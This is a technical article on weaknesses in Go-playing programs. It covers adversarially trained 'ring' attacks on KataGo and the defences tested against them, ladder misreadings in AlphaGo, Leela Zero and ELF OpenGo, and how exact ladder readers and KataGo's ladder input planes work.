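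About 40% of the way through its training, the adversary used a simpler attack, in which it could usually capture a large group on the move after KataGo's mistake. This worked against raw networks but almost never against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The adversary began to beat search consistently only when it learned to set up captures several moves in advance.

In matches, extra search might help KataGo simply by making it less likely to form a ring. To test its choice of moves separately, Wang and colleagues gave it positions from lost games where it had one last chance to win. The table shows how often its top move was correct.

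| Visits | Correct in 10 selected positions | Correct in 6 positions three moves from capture |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

In the last of the six short positions, KataGo was still wrong after a million visits but right after 2.5 million. In five other positions, taken from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it chose a losing move every time, even after a billion visits. Larger searches therefore correct many of these errors, but an adversary trained against search can create positions that no practical amount of search can solve.

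A player who rarely misses an obvious reply can still fail when many are needed. Wang and colleagues built a position in which Black can connect several columns of stones and capture a large white group. Whenever White threatens to separate two columns, Black only has to connect them. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games. If there were 20 such threats, an error rate of about 2.5% per reply would produce that result.

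### Training on ring positions

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with large rings. He chose these positions from the adversary's games and spent hours adding contrasting versions, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. By May 2023, the original adversary won 6% of games against a new KataGo network without search, and none of 400 games when KataGo used 1,600 visits.

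Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks. It won 47% of 400 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 against KataGo with 100,000. It still captured a ring, but in the researchers' example the ring was at the middle of one side instead of in a corner. Its win rate against the original network fell from 97% to 56%.

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in 2024. The first was KataGo's own training on hand-made positions, which by then were the starting points for a few tenths of a percent of its self-play games. The second alternated between training KataGo and training an adversary against it, for nine rounds. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The third replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer. The team then trained new adversaries against each defended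 program.

| Defence | Attack | Visits by the defended program | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
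| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't need a ring, KataGo gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the capture. A group that had seemed dead therefore survives. The attack was less effective against larger searches.

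The nine rounds of training made KataGo harder to attack. With at least 16 visits, it usually beat the adversary it had just trained against and all the earlier ones. At 4,096 visits, it also nearly always beat the separately trained adversary. But the final adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, after using about a quarter as much computation as its target. People find the different rings about equally easy to handle, but KataGo learned to handle particular kinds of ring without fully learning what they have in common.

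Preparing many more attacks might eventually close these gaps, but would take a lot of computation. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them.

The vision transformer's losses are evidence against convolution being the root cause. Even the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 × 11. Wu's explanation could still be partly right, because a transformer's self-play games also contain very few large rings, and it might learn a different shortcut that fails on them. In his 2023 comments, Wu said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

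### The newer networks

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and a newer ring attack to KataGo's training. The May 2024 network in the table had trained on these positions but still lost most of its games to the larger ring. In Scientific American, Wu calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

KataGo's move to transformers in August 2026 makes the 2024 results harder to apply to its current networks. The earlier transformer was weaker than KataGo at the same number of visits and had no special training on rings, so its 78% loss rate doesn't predict how the new networks would do. Shin Jinseo's two wins against KataGo in 2026 apparently did not involve this kind of attack, so they don't show whether the new networks are vulnerable to it. A fair test would be to train a new adversary against these networks, since the 2023 and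 2024 networks also did well against attacks already used against them.

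## Ladder failures in public play and the ladder readers added to programs

The ring attacks came from opponents trained to find a weakness, but programs have also misread forced lines in ordinary public games. Several developers responded by adding conventional code that reads ladders exactly.

### Lee Sedol's move 78

The best-known of these failures, AlphaGo's loss to Lee Sedol on 13 March 2016, did not involve a ladder. AlphaGo had won the first three games against Lee, one of the world's strongest players. In the fourth, Lee had White and played move 78 at L11, wedging between black stones at K11 and M11. AlphaGo answered at K10. According to WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016), Demis Hassabis, who led the team that built AlphaGo, called this reply a mistake. The value network still gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning at move 79, and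 its estimate fell sharply only at move 87. AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

Google wrote after the match that, based on AlphaGo's data, a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing move 78, Lee's wedge. AlphaGo's search took its priors from a network trained on human moves, so the move's prior was probably about 0.0001. With that prior, the search in the earlier example of a critical low-prior move would first try the move after about 220,000 visits instead of about 3,600. AlphaGo may have given the wedge few visits or none when it chose its previous moves.

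The low prior can't explain why AlphaGo replied badly and overrated its position for several more moves, because AlphaGo could search the replies directly once Lee's stone was on the board. It must also have misjudged later positions or overlooked some of Lee's follow-up moves.

Move 78 may not have been a refutation. Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, reports that Redmond, a professional who commented on the match, was convinced after reviewing the game that the move "didn't actually work". In apetresc's forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016), Uberdude recalls that two other commentators couldn't make it work against correct replies. If they are right, AlphaGo's position was sound until it played K10, and the search had missed the need for an accurate answer.

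### Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo on public servers

In January 2018, when Leela Zero played at about amateur 1-dan level, Uberdude reported in the forum thread *Leela Zero Stuck* (2018) that it was having "ladder troubles" against a human on OGS, an online Go server. Another player in the thread, kwhyte, predicted that a network would first learn to treat every unclear ladder as working. Running from a ladder that works loses far more than chasing one that fails.

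The problem remained in November 2018, when the program was much stronger. In *LeelaZero adventures on Fox*, Uberdude describes relaying moves for its 15-block network 157 on the Fox server, with an average of about 5,000 visits per move. It won all of its first 48 games. In one of them, against a 7-dan player, it still gave atari to start a broken ladder after 15,000 visits. The opponent extended, and the program soon found that the ladder failed. The local result was poor, but the program was winning again a dozen moves later.

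Later, the program made the same mistake in the same opening sequence against an 8-dan player, who kept the advantage and won. Uberdude also contributed to this loss by clicking on the wrong point once, which lowered the program's estimated chance of winning by about 10 percentage points.

When Uberdude examined the opening position, a search of about 20,000 visits predicted that Black would play in the corner, as if the ladder worked, instead of escaping. A newer network, number 188, switched to the right move within 90 seconds, while network 157 still chose the ladder after two minutes.

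Uberdude also noticed that Leela Zero tended at first to treat all ladders as working, as kwhyte had predicted, while ELF OpenGo tended to treat them all as failing. ELF OpenGo's tendency is the opposite of what kwhyte predicted, so kwhyte's reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

ELF OpenGo also misread ladders in published games. In May 2018, Uberdude reported in *Facebook release Zero bot, open source code/weights* on 998 games between ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. ELF OpenGo won 980, and at least one of its 18 losses came from a misread ladder. In a game against a professional, it ran from a working ladder and lost two stones, but soon regained the lead.

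A program can make serious ladder errors and still play very strongly. In March 2018, two months after the report from OGS, Leela Zero beat the professional Hajin Lee while using only about ten seconds per move, according to Bonobo's forum thread *Hajin Lee (Haylee) vs. Leela Zero* (2018).

### A broken ladder after 500,000 visits

KataGo's best-documented ladder failure came later, although its network receives the results of exact ladder searches as input. In *KataGo Ladder Blindness*, posted in December 2021, sunshower showed a position from a game KataGo had played against Leela Zero about six months earlier. KataGo, playing Black, chose a move that relied on a ladder several moves later. The ladder didn't work, so the move lost the game.

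Despite training since June, KataGo's highest-rated 40-block network still recommended the wrong move after more than 500,000 visits. The last network from an earlier training run, also with 40 blocks, handled the position correctly. KataGo's author replied that the program seemed to be misreading a deep tactic involving a ladder breaker, and that he would see whether the position could be useful for training.

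A single position like this shows that a particular network can fail despite a large search. An older network of similar size got it right, so 40 blocks are enough to handle this position. But this doesn't show that the newer networks are generally worse at reading ladders. Training changes many judgements at once, so a later network may misjudge this position and still correctly judge hundreds of others that the older one got wrong.

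Public cases also don't show how often programs misread ladders, because people post surprising failures, not the many ladders that programs read correctly. Uberdude's 48 wins and ELF OpenGo's 998 games provide some context, but a program can misread a ladder and still win if its opponent fails to punish the error.

### How an exact ladder reader works

An exact ladder reader plays out the ladder on a copy of the board, without using a neural network. It can be very simple because it considers only ataris and the replies to them. Suppose White is chasing a black group:

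1. When the group has one liberty and Black is to move, the reader tries extending to that liberty. It also tries capturing any adjacent white stones that are in atari. If the group then has three or more liberties, Black has escaped. If it still has only one, White captures it. If it has two, the reader goes to step 2.
2. When the group has two liberties and White is to move, White can give atari in only two ways, by filling one liberty or the other. The reader tries one of them and returns to step 1. If Black escapes, the reader takes back those moves and tries the other atari. If both fail, Black escapes.

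The ladder works if White has a successful atari at every turn, whatever Black replies. Checking this takes an ordinary minimax search with a very short list of moves.

Moving the D4 ladder twelve columns right and twelve rows up gives a short example. Black has a stone at Q16, White has stones at P16, Q15, Q17 and R15, and the rest of the board is empty. The table traces a ladder reader that tries the wrong atari first at each of White's first two turns.

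| Position read | Move | Black's liberties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black R16 | 2 | Continue |
| 2 | White R17 | 1 | Continue |
| 3 | Black S16 | 3 | Escape; return to position 1 |
| 4 | White S16 | 1 | Continue |
| 5 | Black R17 | 2 | Continue |
| 6 | White S17 | 1 | Continue |
| 7 | Black R18 | 3 | Escape; return to position 5 |
| 8 | White R18 | 1 | Continue |
| 9 | Black S17 | 2 | Continue |
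| 10 | White T17 | 1 | Continue |
| 11 | Black S18 | 2 | Continue |
| 12 | White S19 | 1 | Continue |
| 13 | Black T18 | 1 | White can capture |
| 14 | White T19 | 0 | Captured |

The ladder reader examines 14 positions. Ten belong to the ladder itself, and it would have examined only those if it had tried the right atari first each time. The other four come from two wrong ataris and Black's answers to them.

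The ladder reader examines 58 positions in the full D4 ladder if it always tries the right atari first, and 110 if it tries the wrong one first wherever one exists. With the ladder breaker at Q16, it has to refute both ataris at every turn, so it reads 45 positions along the main line and 44 in the side branches, or 89 in all. A computer can do this in less than a millisecond. Moving the breaker by one point causes no special difficulty, because the reader checks the liberties directly.

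Some ladders take much longer to read. In *Combinatoric ladder*, KataGo's author suggests that his six-branch example, which already takes millions of positions to read, could be extended around the board with five or six more branches. A practical ladder reader therefore needs a search limit and a way to report that it has no answer. The University of Alberta's *GoLadder.h File Reference* lists four possible results for the ladder code in its Go program Fuego: captured, escaped, unsettled and unknown.

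A reported escape is also less certain than a reported capture. GNU Go has a more general reader that treats any group with five liberties as safe, and requires fewer liberties deeper in the search. According to its documentation, the captures this reader finds are usually reliable, but a group it reports as defended may still be unable to live. A ladder reader that stops at three liberties has the same limitation, since White might still be able to catch the group in a net, a loose enclosure that doesn't begin with an atari.

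### Two ways to use the result

A program can give the ladder reader's results to its neural network as extra input, or use a separate module to change the move it plays.

Like AlphaGo and the network of Maddison and colleagues, KataGo uses the first method. Four of its 18 board-shaped inputs are ladder planes, according to Wu's 2020 paper. One marks moves that catch an opponent's group in a ladder. The other three mark stones that a ladder could capture, with one plane each for the current position, the position one turn ago and the position two turns ago. The network can compare these three to detect when a recent move created or broke a ladder.

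The program has to fill in these planes for every position the network evaluates, so they cover ladders that arise deep in the search as well as those on the current board. They also save the search from having to read the same ladder again in every variation where it occurs.

Darkforest used a separate ladder module instead. Such a module can reliably stop a program from trying to escape a working ladder, even if the network gives the move a high probability. But a check on the final move doesn't correct the search's estimates of other ladders further down the tree. The module also needs a rule for when to intervene, since the best move may be to ignore a small ladder and play somewhere more valuable, whereas a network can evaluate the ladder together with the rest of the position.

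Exact ladder code doesn't remove every error from a search that relies on random playouts. In dsmic's bug report *ladder examples*, a user of the program Oakfoam posted positions in which a ladder had ruined the game. The developer added ladder code, but found that playouts could still go badly wrong when a separate playout feature was on.

### What KataGo gained from its extra inputs

Wu tested the value of KataGo's Go-specific inputs by training a version whose only inputs were the stones, the previous moves and the rules. After about two days of training, this version was rated 1,168 Elo and the standard version 1,329, a gap that corresponds to the standard version winning about 72% of games. The version without the Go-specific inputs needed about 1.55 times as much training computation as the standard version to reach 1,168.

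The test does not isolate the effect of the ladder inputs. Wu also removed the liberty counts, the planes marking areas that are certainly safe, an input related to the scoring and two small adjustments that speed up the end of the game. Any of these could account for part of the difference. The training run was also too short to show whether a network without the inputs would eventually catch up.

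Other changes contributed more to KataGo's training efficiency than these inputs did. Removing global pooling multiplied the computation needed for training by 1.60, and removing the extra training targets for territory and score multiplied it by 1.65. Wu estimates that all the tested changes together made training about nine times as efficient.

The best evidence on ladders themselves is an informal report by KataGo's author. After he added the ladder inputs, the program no longer misread common ladders, as far as he could tell, and was good at judging tactics that depended on them.

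These inputs should be especially useful to small networks. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page offers a six-block network, released in April 2025, that may match many older ten-block networks in normal games. According to the page, it has too few layers to take in the whole board at once and may be unusually weak in capturing races and fights involving very large groups. The page's caveats don't mention ladders, perhaps because the input planes supply ladder results regardless of the network's depth.

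KataGo's move to transformers in August 2026 probably doesn't make exact reading redundant, given the errors that remained in Ju and colleagues' mixed network.

### Learning from the rules alone

The main objection to ladder inputs is that they conflict with AlphaGo Zero's aim of learning Go from the rules without human knowledge of the game. A participant in the *Leela Zero progress thread* acknowledges that Leela Zero could technically have them, but defends leaving them out as more elegant and calls its weakness in ladders "a design choice". Facebook's developers made the same choice for ELF OpenGo. According to Uberdude, they confirmed that it had trouble with ladders but added no special fix.

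The objection has some force, because a person had to know that ladders matter, choose which moves to search and decide that three liberties count as an escape. The ladder reader does apply only the rules of Go, and KataGo still starts from random play without human games. But a researcher who wants a method that works on unfamiliar problems can't assume that somebody will supply the equivalent of a ladder reader. Adding one to ELF OpenGo would also have hidden one of the most informative failures of its training method.

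The objection is much weaker for a program meant to play or analyse Go. There is little reason to make a neural network use thousands of visits on a question that ordinary code can answer in a few hundred steps. Wu notes that AlphaZero succeeds without such inputs but argues that it is far from making them obsolete.

A stronger practical criticism is that the fix only helps with ladders. The ladder planes don't help with the large rings in the previous section or with fights like the one after Lee Sedol's move 78, in a game AlphaGo lost despite its ladder input. Developers would have to recognise every other forced pattern that causes trouble and then write a special reader for it.

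### Ladders the reader gets wrong

Even for ladders, the reader determines only whether White can capture a particular group through a continuous series of ataris. A correct result can still lead a program to the wrong move.

White is sometimes right to chase a black group in a broken ladder, because each atari adds a white stone along the path and those stones may help kill another black group on the far side of the board. Lee Sedol did this in a famous game. KataGo's author says that the ladder inputs made the program weaker in such positions, because it spends less effort on a chase that the inputs mark as a failure. He accepted this weakness because he estimates that ordinary ladders are at least 100 times as common.

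Ladder readers can also misjudge ladders that involve a ko. Suppose Black can escape only by capturing one white stone in a ko. White may not recapture immediately, so a simple reader marks the group as escaping. But if White has a large enough threat elsewhere, White can play it and, after Black answers, recapture and continue the ladder. The result depends on both players' threats across the whole board, but the reader examines only moves that affect the fleeing group.

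The ladder reader also can't account for a ladder breaker that Black creates with a forcing move elsewhere, such as a threat at Q16 in the D4 ladder. It correctly finds that White can capture the D4 stone on the current board, but that result no longer holds once White has answered the threat.

KataGo's ladder planes show the new result as soon as its search reaches the position after Q16. But the search first has to give that move enough visits, sometimes many moves before the ladder begins. The failure that sunshower reported was probably of this kind. If so, the program had exact ladder results for every position it searched but used too few of its 500,000 visits on the moves that created the breaker.
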